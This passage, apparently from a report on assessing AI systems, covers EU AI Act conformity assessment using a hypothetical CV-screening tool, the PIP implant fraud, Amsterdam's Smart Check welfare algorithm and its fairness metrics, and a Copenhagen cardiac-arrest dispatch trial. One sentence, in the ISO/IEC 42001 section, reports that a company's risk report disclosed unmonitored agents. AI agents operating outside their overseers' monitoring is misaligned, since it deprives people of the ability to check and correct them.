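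Providers can interpret the Act's vague words with the help of *harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, if a system follows a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The presumption can be rebutted, and providers may show compliance in another way, but most will probably prefer to follow the standards.

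The first such standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286, covers quality management. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard's abstract, in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, describes requirements for organisations that provide AI systems. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that the draft was meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft out for comment in May.

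Providers therefore got official guidance on organising their procedures before they got guidance on managing a system's risks. This order may make sense, since procedures are easier to standardise across industries. But a company could follow EN 18286 fully and still have no agreed answer to how accurate or fair its product must be.

### A CV-screening tool, step by step

Suppose a vendor builds a tool that reads CVs and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. The vendor plans to sell it to private employers after the high-risk rules start to apply.

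| Step | What the step produces | Document or test | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | A written assessment, if the vendor claims the tool is not high-risk | Document | Vendor |
| Review of risks and data | A list of risks and an analysis of bias | Both | Vendor |
| Performance testing | Results against thresholds set in advance | Test | Vendor |
| Technical file and instructions | A description of the tool, its tests and its limits | Document | Vendor |
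| Quality management system | Policies and procedures | Document | Vendor, or a certifier it chooses to hire |
| Internal control | A comparison of the files with the requirements | Review of documents | Vendor |
| Declaration, registration and CE marking | A signed statement, a database entry and a mark | Document | Vendor |
| Use | Oversight, logs and notices to applicants | Practice, partly documented | Employer |
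| Monitoring | Data on performance and reports of serious incidents | Document, based on real use | Vendor, and an authority if it investigates |

**Classification.** Annex III lists tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Under Article 6, however, a provider can conclude that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance if it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that only converts CVs to a common layout might qualify for this exception. The scoring tool almost certainly would not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's likely performance at work.

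A vendor could still describe its scores as "preparatory" and claim the exemption. It would have to document its reasons before selling the tool, show them to an authority on request, and enter a short summary in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this registration crucial for public accountability in its recitals, but reduced the information that providers must submit. New York has no such register, which is one reason for its null compliance. The EU database should show which providers have decided that their systems are exempt, but not which ones never considered Annex III.

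The Commission's guidelines on classification were due by February 2026. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that they were still in draft when the Omnibus appeared in July.

**Testing.** The vendor accepts that its tool is high-risk and tests it on 2,000 past applications, half from women. It decides in advance that women's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of men's. The tool selects 50% of applicants with an unbroken career and 30% of those who have taken a long break:

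| | No career break | Career break | Selected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 460 of 1,000 (46%) |
| Men | 490 of 980 | 6 of 20 | 496 of 1,000 (49.6%) |

The women's rate is 0.46/0.496 = 0.93 of the men's, so the tool easily meets the vendor's own threshold. But applicants who took a break are only 0.6 times as likely to get through as those who did not, and 200 of the 220 who took breaks are women, many of them perhaps mothers. The vendor ran the test honestly, but it did not detect this problem.

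An authority might later argue that Article 10 required the vendor to look for this bias. The vendor could reply that nobody can test every combination of characteristics. An outside assessor might not have thought of career breaks either, but would have had no incentive to stop testing at the first good result.

After internal control, the vendor signs a declaration of conformity under its "sole responsibility" and adds the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU rules. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. The CV tool's mark has no number, so an attentive employer could tell that no notified body had assessed the tool. The vendor must also put the declaration and the instructions in the public database, so anyone can read the accuracy the vendor claims, but not the test reports behind it.

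**Use and monitoring.** The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell applicants that it uses the system. The tool must be designed so that its overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output, though experiments on human reviewers suggest that this bias is hard to overcome. Public bodies and some others must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using a high-risk system, but a private employer that uses one for hiring generally does not have to.

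The vendor must collect data on how the tool performs and must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could count. This monitoring is the first step that produces evidence about real applicants. That evidence depends heavily on the employers, who hold much of the data, and on whether anyone thinks to compare applicants with and without career breaks.

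### When a compliant system is still dangerous

Articles 82 and 83 of the Act come close to distinguishing form from substance. Article 83, "Formal non-compliance", covers faults such as a missing CE marking or declaration. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests.

Suppose rejected applicants complain about the CV tool, and the national *market surveillance authority*, which polices products already on sale, finds the pattern of career breaks. The authority first evaluates whether the tool complies with the Act. If the tool does not comply, the authority can order the vendor to correct or withdraw it. If the tool does comply, the authority consults the national body responsible for fundamental rights. If the authority still finds a risk, it must require the vendor or another responsible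 company to remove that risk by a deadline. The correction must cover every affected copy sold in the EU. The authority's government informs the Commission, which reviews whether the measure is justified.

Under Article 82, a vendor cannot use a complete file as a defence against having to fix its product, which is an advantage over New York's law. The article also goes further than the bank's log of signatures would suggest, because "complies" here means meeting the Act's actual requirements, not just having the paperwork. The legislators accepted that a system could meet all of those requirements and still be harmful. EU product law has long contained a similar rule for other goods.

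Article 82 depends on someone noticing a problem, because an authority acts under it only after it has sufficient reason to suspect a risk. An applicant with a career break sees only their own rejection and cannot tell from it whether the tool routinely rejects people like them. The Act helps by requiring notice to applicants and giving people a right to complain and, in many cases, to an explanation of the decision. Authorities can also demand the provider's documentation and data, and sometimes its source code. But New York's experience suggests that complaints are a poor way to find faulty hiring tools, so an authority that waits for them may rarely use Article 82.

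### No record yet

There is no record of how well this assessment works, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, and explains that the delay allows time to put standards and support measures in place. The recitals also cite the late establishment of national authorities as a reason.

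Some systems will avoid the requirements for longer. According to the recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model as long as the design does not change significantly. A vendor that sells its first copy on 1 December 2027 could keep selling that version to private employers without a conformity assessment. It would then have a reason to avoid significant design changes, even those that would make the tool fairer.

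For now, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Two useful comparisons are an existing certificate for AI management and a scandal over a medical product with a CE marking.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation manages its AI. A company can hire an independent certifier to check that it has such a system and follows it. The certificate covers the organisation's management, or a defined part of it, and does not establish that any particular model is accurate, fair or safe.

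The CV vendor could earn this certificate with the tool described above. Its procedures might require a bias test before each release, and the certifier might confirm that staff had run and recorded one. This would be good evidence against a policy-practice gap, but a means-ends gap would remain because the test would still have missed the career breaks.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate, but its Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed unmonitored agents and other lapses. A buyer should therefore not read the certificate as a statement about how the company's AI behaves. The lapses don't show that the certifier made a mistake, since no management standard guarantees that there will be none, and good procedures may have helped the company find and report them. Finding out whether certification helps would require comparing error rates or incidents at similar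 organisations with and without it.

ISO/IEC 42001 also gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate European standard, EN 18286, which is more closely tied to the Act's legal duties. But it is also a management system standard, so the same caution applies.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold CE-marked breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. For years PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

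According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine the company's business records or have the implants tested. The founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the auditors. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

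The court held that, under the rules, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on signs that a device might not comply. EU law on medical devices now requires unannounced audits.

PIP's fraud was a policy-practice gap that a certified quality system did not expose. The case shows the risk of any assessment that relies on files the assessed company controls. It also shows that adding a notified body may not be enough, since PIP had one. No assessor arrived unannounced and cut open an implant, and the first signs of trouble came from patients' bodies rather than the paperwork.

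The PIP case gives little evidence of how often AI providers will cheat, because PIP was one company and many honest manufacturers use the same kind of procedure. The vendor of the CV tool also deceived nobody, so an inspector looking for fraud would have found nothing wrong. A test of one copy of a program can cover every identical copy, whereas PIP could fill two implants differently. But a provider can change software overnight, and the same copy may treat applicants well at one employer and badly at another.

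### Should providers assess themselves?

In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission favored internal control combined with strong enforcement after sale, because the technology was new and expertise in auditing it was only starting to accumulate. It estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000, on top of the cost of meeting the requirements. Providers know their systems best, and a shortage of qualified notified bodies could keep useful products off the market for months without making them safer. The provider also takes legal responsibility when it signs the declaration, and can face heavy fines if the system doesn't comply.

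Industry's complaints about cost have had some effect. The Omnibus followed consultations with companies and others, and its recitals acknowledge that late standards and national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. It lets small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems use a simplified quality management system, which previously only the very smallest could use.

Critics object to both the self-assessment and the standards. A provider that has spent two years on a product has an interest in finding its risks acceptable, even if it is sincere. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argued that much of the real rule-making would happen through standardisation. They objected that private bodies in which industry has more expertise and influence than consumer groups would in effect decide questions about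 fundamental rights.

That concern is still current. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. As a partial safeguard, the Act allows the Commission, under certain conditions, to write its own specifications if harmonised standards deal inadequately with fundamental rights. Authorities can also identify a defective standard as the reason a system failed.

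The argument for self-assessment, that few people can yet audit AI, seems reasonable for the first few years but gets weaker as more people learn how. It also depends on enforcement after sale, which was supposed to balance self-assessment, and national authorities have been slow to start. If they inspect few systems, almost nobody will check the providers' self-assessments.

Article 43 lets the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to the other uses in Annex III, taking account of how well internal control prevents harm and whether enough qualified assessors exist. The Commission will need evidence to decide, and authorities could start collecting some in 2028. They could choose, say, 50 CV-screening tools at random, test them on real applications without the vendors' help, and count how many perform as badly for some group as the tool in the career-breaks example. A random sample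 would also include vendors nobody has complained about.

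## Following the whole set of recommendations: Amsterdam's welfare-screening algorithm

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems have no results yet, but Amsterdam had already tried something similar. From 2019 to 2023 the city developed Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), an algorithm that picked out welfare applications for investigation. City staff assessed its risks, tested it for bias, chose a type of model that people can understand, consulted welfare recipients and published a description of it. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Amsterdam followed "every piece of advice in the Responsible AI playbook". But Smart Check's results on real applicants were so poor that the city ended the project.

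The evidence on this case is unusually good because the city gave reporters from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, several versions of the model and ran the reporters' tests on its own data. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are comparatively few independent evaluations of AI systems that public bodies use.

### What the city wanted to build

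When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the applicant's home unannounced, and the investigation may delay payments. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said this can mean the city has "wrongly harassed people".

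Officials knew that algorithms could make this worse. The Dutch government had used one to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were falsely accused. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted an applicant's gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors.

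The city wanted Smart Check to do better than both the old algorithms and the caseworkers. It aimed to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It estimated that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 features of each application, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a stand-in for ethnic origin.

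The model was an *explainable boosting machine*. This type of model learns a separate curve for each feature, such as one showing how risk changes with an applicant's assets. The score is the sum of the values from these curves, sometimes with a few extra terms for pairs of features. A caseworker can therefore see how much each feature raised or lowered a particular score. Many other machine-learning models combine their inputs in ways that are hard to follow.

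This kind of transparency helps an applicant dispute a score, but does little to reveal bias between groups. Nationality was not one of the 15 features, so it would not appear in the explanation of any score, even if the model flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often. Somebody would have to compare how often the model flags each group to discover that.

### The reviewers who approved and the council that objected

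*Researchworthiness*, the entry on Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, lists several formal assessments that the city completed, covering data protection, human rights, the use of AI and information security. The entry also describes human oversight. One employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision. Staff would receive training and instructions to guard against automation bias.

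The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the project and approved it. The Participation Council did not approve the project. This advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others represented the people Smart Check would screen. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022, after two more meetings, the council asked the city to stop the project.

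*Slimme Check* (2024), published on the city's own research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, summarises the council's reasons. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, and it objected to the city's use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

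The point about proportion matters because a model can catch most serious problems and still flag more applications wrongly than correctly. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications have a serious problem, and a model catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It flags 24 applications correctly and 97 wrongly. Any search for something rare has this difficulty, even when people do the searching, and removing bias between groups does not solve it.

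The developers responded by removing year of birth and reducing the number of variables, then continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, doubted that the whole council would have supported the idea, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. He may be right, and an advisory council has no veto. But although the affected people had asked for the project to end, the city could now truthfully record that it had consulted them and changed the design in response.

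Elected politicians had even less influence. City council members learned about Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

### Four measures of fairness

To test for bias, the city first had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports compares four possible measures, using the first version of the model. Its percentages imply roughly these results for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

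| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Wrongly flagged (*false positives*) | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, but needed investigation | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, and did not need investigation | 226 | 393 |

The four measures use the same counts but divide them differently. "Innocent" here means only that an application did not need investigation, because many of the problems investigators find are honest mistakes.

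| Measure | What it describes | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged applicants as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applicants as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged applicants as a share of innocent applicants | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged applicants as a share of flagged applicants | 33.33% | 39.60% |

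On the first three measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. An innocent non-Dutch applicant had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant. But the false discovery rate, the share of flagged applicants who were innocent, was higher for Dutch applicants (40%) than for non-Dutch applicants (33%). Someone who looked only at this measure could conclude that the model flagged Dutch applicants too readily.

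This happens because the two groups have different *base rates*, the share of applicants who need investigation according to the city's records. The counts above give a base rate of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. Both are far higher than 3%, probably because these cases came largely from past investigations, where a caseworker already suspected a problem. A flag on a non-Dutch applicant is therefore more likely to be right, even though the model also flags more of the innocent applicants in that group.

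### The measure Amsterdam chose

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) helps developers choose a fairness measure with a decision tree, adapted from one by the University of Chicago. Developers first decide whether fairness concerns how many people the system selects or what errors it makes. If it concerns errors, they consider whether they trust their data and whether the system punishes people or helps them. For a punitive system, false positives matter most. Finally, they choose whose point of view to take: that of everyone in a group (false positive share), innocent people (false positive rate), or people the system has flagged (false discovery rate).

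Amsterdam chose the false positive share because an investigation can harm someone who has done nothing wrong, and the city wanted each group to carry the same burden of wrongful investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also practical, as the handbook mentions, because it requires only the number of false positives and the size of the group. To calculate the false positive rate, the city would also need to know how many of the people it never investigated were innocent.

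This was a sensible choice, but it doesn't guarantee that innocent people in each group face the same risk. Suppose the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.70%, with the same base rates. Because only about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants are innocent, their false positive rate would be 13.70/40.3, or 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. The model would pass the city's test, but innocent non-Dutch applicants would still be noticeably more likely to face an investigation than innocent Dutch applicants.

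The step about trusting the data also matters because every measure of error is calculated as if the investigators' verdicts were correct. The handbook suggests that teams can usually trust such labels, but Lighthouse reports that the city admitted its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators were harsher on foreigners, some of the 354 "correctly flagged" non-Dutch applicants were really innocent, and the true disparity was larger than the measured one. For teams that don't trust their labels, the handbook's tree leads to *counterfactual fairness*, which means that the result would stay the same if the same person had, say, a different nationality. This is hard to work out, and the handbook acknowledges that experts often disagree about how to do it.

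### How reweighting changed the model

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Guo and colleagues report that men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

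The city also ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers used *reweighting*, which makes some past cases count more than others during training. A standard version of the method works like this:

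1. Sort the past cases into four categories, by nationality (Western or non-Western) and by whether the application needed investigation.
2. Calculate how many cases each category would contain if nationality and outcome were unrelated.
3. Divide that number by the actual number of cases in the category. The result is the weight of each case in it.
4. Train the model again, so that an error on a case counts in proportion to its weight.

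Here is an invented example with 1,000 past cases from each group:

| | Actual cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, needed investigation | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Western, did not need it | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Western, needed investigation | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Western, did not need it | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |

In the original data, 60% of non-Western applicants and 40% of Western ones needed investigation. In the weighted data, both figures are 50%, so features that are more common among non-Western applicants are less useful for prediction. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions. The developers needed people's nationality to calculate the weights, but the finished model did not use it to score anyone.

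It seemed to work. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. De Koning took the results as sufficient reason to continue.

However, the correction adjusted only for nationality and had side effects. Lighthouse found that the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and this gap grew as well. The city did not notice the effect on parents because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned in a letter that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups,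 such as women with a migration background.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Some conflict between these measures is unavoidable. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *d* its false discovery rate and *m* the share of problem applications that the model misses. The model correctly flags *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. For each correct flag, there are *d*/(1 − *d*) wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the innocent share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives:

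false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) × (1 − *m*)

For non-Dutch applicants, this is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44, and for Dutch applicants it is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26, as in the table. If the city made *d* and *m* equal for both groups, the first factor would still be 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch applicants, so the false positive rate would be about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants.

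Chouldechova showed this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. If base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot have the same false discovery rate, false positive rate and miss rate for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their three fairness conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

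*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a score means the same thing in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At any common threshold, the group with the higher base rate has a larger share of its innocent members flagged and a smaller share of its problem cases missed. Amsterdam's first model showed the same pattern, missing about 41% of the problem applications from non-Dutch people and 56% of those from Dutch people. Separate thresholds for the two groups could equalise the error rates, but the city would then treat people with identical scores differently because of their nationality.

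Lighthouse draws a stronger conclusion than the mathematics supports. It writes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". The theorems show only that the gaps can't all be zero. They can all shrink at once if the model gets better at telling applicants apart. Suppose an improved model wrongly flags 40 fewer non-Dutch applicants per 1,000 and correctly flags 91 more Dutch ones, with everything else the same:

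| Measure | First model: non-Dutch / Dutch | Improved model: non-Dutch / Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.0% / 34.6% | 49.1% / 43.7% |
| False positive share | 17.7% / 13.7% | 13.7% / 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% / 25.9% | 34.0% / 25.9% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% / 39.6% | 27.9% / 31.4% |

All four gaps are smaller, although the base rates haven't changed. The two groups can even have exactly the same values on some pairs of measures. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that a model can have the same miss rate and false discovery rate in both groups despite different base rates, as long as the false positive rates differ.

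Looking for a fairer model is worthwhile because a city can often improve several measures at once by collecting better information about applicants or correcting bad labels. Reweighting does neither, because it only changes how much each old case counts. It is therefore not so surprising that Amsterdam's gain on one measure came with a loss on another.

### The pilot

In spring 2023 the city began piloting the reweighted model on new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, April to August according to Openresearch.amsterdam, and June to August according to Lighthouse. It probably started in April, a month later than planned, since the two official sources agree on that month. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications.

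Accounts also differ on what caseworkers did. Guo and colleagues write that a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model, while Lighthouse writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register may explain the discrepancy. It describes an employee checking every application the model flagged, while other staff processed the rest and could still refer them for investigation. Staff therefore looked at the applications, but apparently did not screen them without the model's label. If so, both accounts are partly right, because the city had human review but no proper comparison between the old screening and the model.

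Lighthouse and Guo and colleagues both report poor results. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model flagged more people and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

The model may have flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will tend to overestimate risk among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold for flagging. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

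Part of the reversal could be chance. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would then be about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but random variation alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The actual results may have been stronger evidence of a real difference, but a pilot of this size could not distinguish a real difference from chance for small groups.

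This may be why the city's own account is milder. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It also reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's analysis. The two may have used different baselines. Both accounts agree that the city could not show that Smart Check was free of discrimination, which was the deciding point.

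Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. City council members agreed the following April. De Koning and others on the team had wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve the model. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but does not explain why the city stopped using it. The entry still states that the model is better than a member of staff at identifying which applications deserve investigation, and that it treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

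### Did the process work?

One can see Smart Check as a success for responsible AI. The city tested a risky idea on a limited number of people, measured the results, and abandoned it when they were poor. Amsterdam looked for its own failures and let journalists examine them, whereas Cigna's batch denials came to light through leaked documents. If the city had bought a finished product and never tested it for bias by nationality, it might still be using it.

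There is a good deal of truth in this, but tests on applications stopped Smart Check, rather than the impact assessments, the explainable model or the approval of three reviewers. The first test exposed the bias against foreigners, and the second showed that the correction had not lasted. The second test required real applicants to face investigations. It also mattered that an elected council could hold an official to account for the result. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm.

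The journalists' audit found the problem with parents that the city had missed. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse had to send its code to city staff, who ran it and returned the totals. The audit was therefore not strictly independent. Lighthouse acknowledges that the city could have supplied false numbers, though it saw no sign of this, and that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Outsiders could still choose the tests, which a review of documents would not have allowed.

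De Zwart thinks the careful process made it easier to avoid the main question of whether a city should profile welfare applicants at all. He agrees that Amsterdam used every responsible-AI tool, but says it did so for "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". In his view, data about past behaviour cannot legitimately predict what a particular citizen will do. In November 2023 he advised Amsterdam to end the project because the city had not shown the algorithm was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He suggested instead building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

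The city's handbook partly addresses this question. Much like Dignum's "question zero", it tells developers to consider why they should use AI and what other solutions exist, but by then they are already working on a model. The Participation Council raised the same question from outside, and its objection led to a shorter list of variables. IJmker similarly called what counts as justified profiling a matter of politics or ethics that "you cannot put into a checkbox".

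The disagreement continues in the Netherlands. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms, and for public bodies to stop using them before any ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, is less certain. In a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, described in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she concludes that fairness measures can show the size of a difference between groups, but not whether there is a good reason for it. She also points out that a developer can meet a numerical target in countless ways, many of them unrelated to the reason for setting it. She thinks profiling could be acceptable in some cases if an organisation did it really well, but that this may cost so much that the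 money would be better spent on preventing fraud in the first place.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects instead that stopping the algorithm returned applicants to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model treated the same groups worse in the pilot, and without a proper comparison the city could not tell which process was more biased. Berkers described the decision as "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

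Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, would not see this as a reason to bring the model back. Asked about discrimination in the existing system, she said the council had always maintained that it existed. One can agree with her about Smart Check and still think Berkers has identified the least satisfactory part of the outcome. The city applied its fairness test to both the model and the caseworkers, but acted only on the result for the model. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

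## An assessment across all principles: the cardiac-arrest system for emergency calls in Copenhagen

Amsterdam split its review of Smart Check into separate assessments of data protection, human rights, information security and other subjects. In Copenhagen, about 30 people from different fields examined one AI system against all seven of the High-Level Expert Group's requirements and looked for conflicts between the requirements. The system had already gone through a randomised trial, so the findings of this broad assessment can be compared with those of an experiment.

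### Software that listens for cardiac arrest

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) reports on the assessment. It cites estimates that fewer than one in ten people survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital, and that the chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without resuscitation. A dispatcher who recognises an arrest can explain chest compressions to the caller while the ambulance is on its way. But the patient is unconscious, so the dispatcher has to rely on a bystander, who may be panicking or in another room. Arrests are also rare, at about 1% of emergency calls. Copenhagen's 65 or so dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, each handle only 10 to 20 arrests a year, and together they miss about a quarter.

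The city's emergency service worked with Corti, a Danish start-up, on software that listens to emergency calls. One model converts speech to text, and another uses the conversation so far to estimate, second by second, the probability of a cardiac arrest. If the probability passes a threshold, the dispatcher sees an on-screen alert, which they can ignore. An earlier version also used background sounds, because the gasping that can follow an arrest is a strong sign of one. But passing buses and dragged chairs sounded similar, so the designers limited the model to words.

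### The model against the dispatchers

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran the software on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 were about a cardiac arrest. They compared its results with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised (*sensitivity*) | 772 of 918 (84%) | 665 of 918 (72%) |
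| Other calls correctly left alone (*specificity*) | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 21% | 33% |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |

The model identified 117 arrests that the dispatchers missed, while they identified 10 that it missed. It also raised more false alarms, but a missed arrest is usually much worse than an unnecessary ambulance. No dispatcher in this study saw an alert, so these promising results could not show how dispatchers would respond to one.

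### The randomised trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested this on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The model processed 169,049 calls, about three-quarters of the total, because its servers were too small to run without interruptions. For 5,242 calls that it flagged, a random number generator decided whether the dispatcher would see the alert. The researchers then removed the false alarms and certain other calls, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation, which left 654 arrests confirmed by a national register.

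| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

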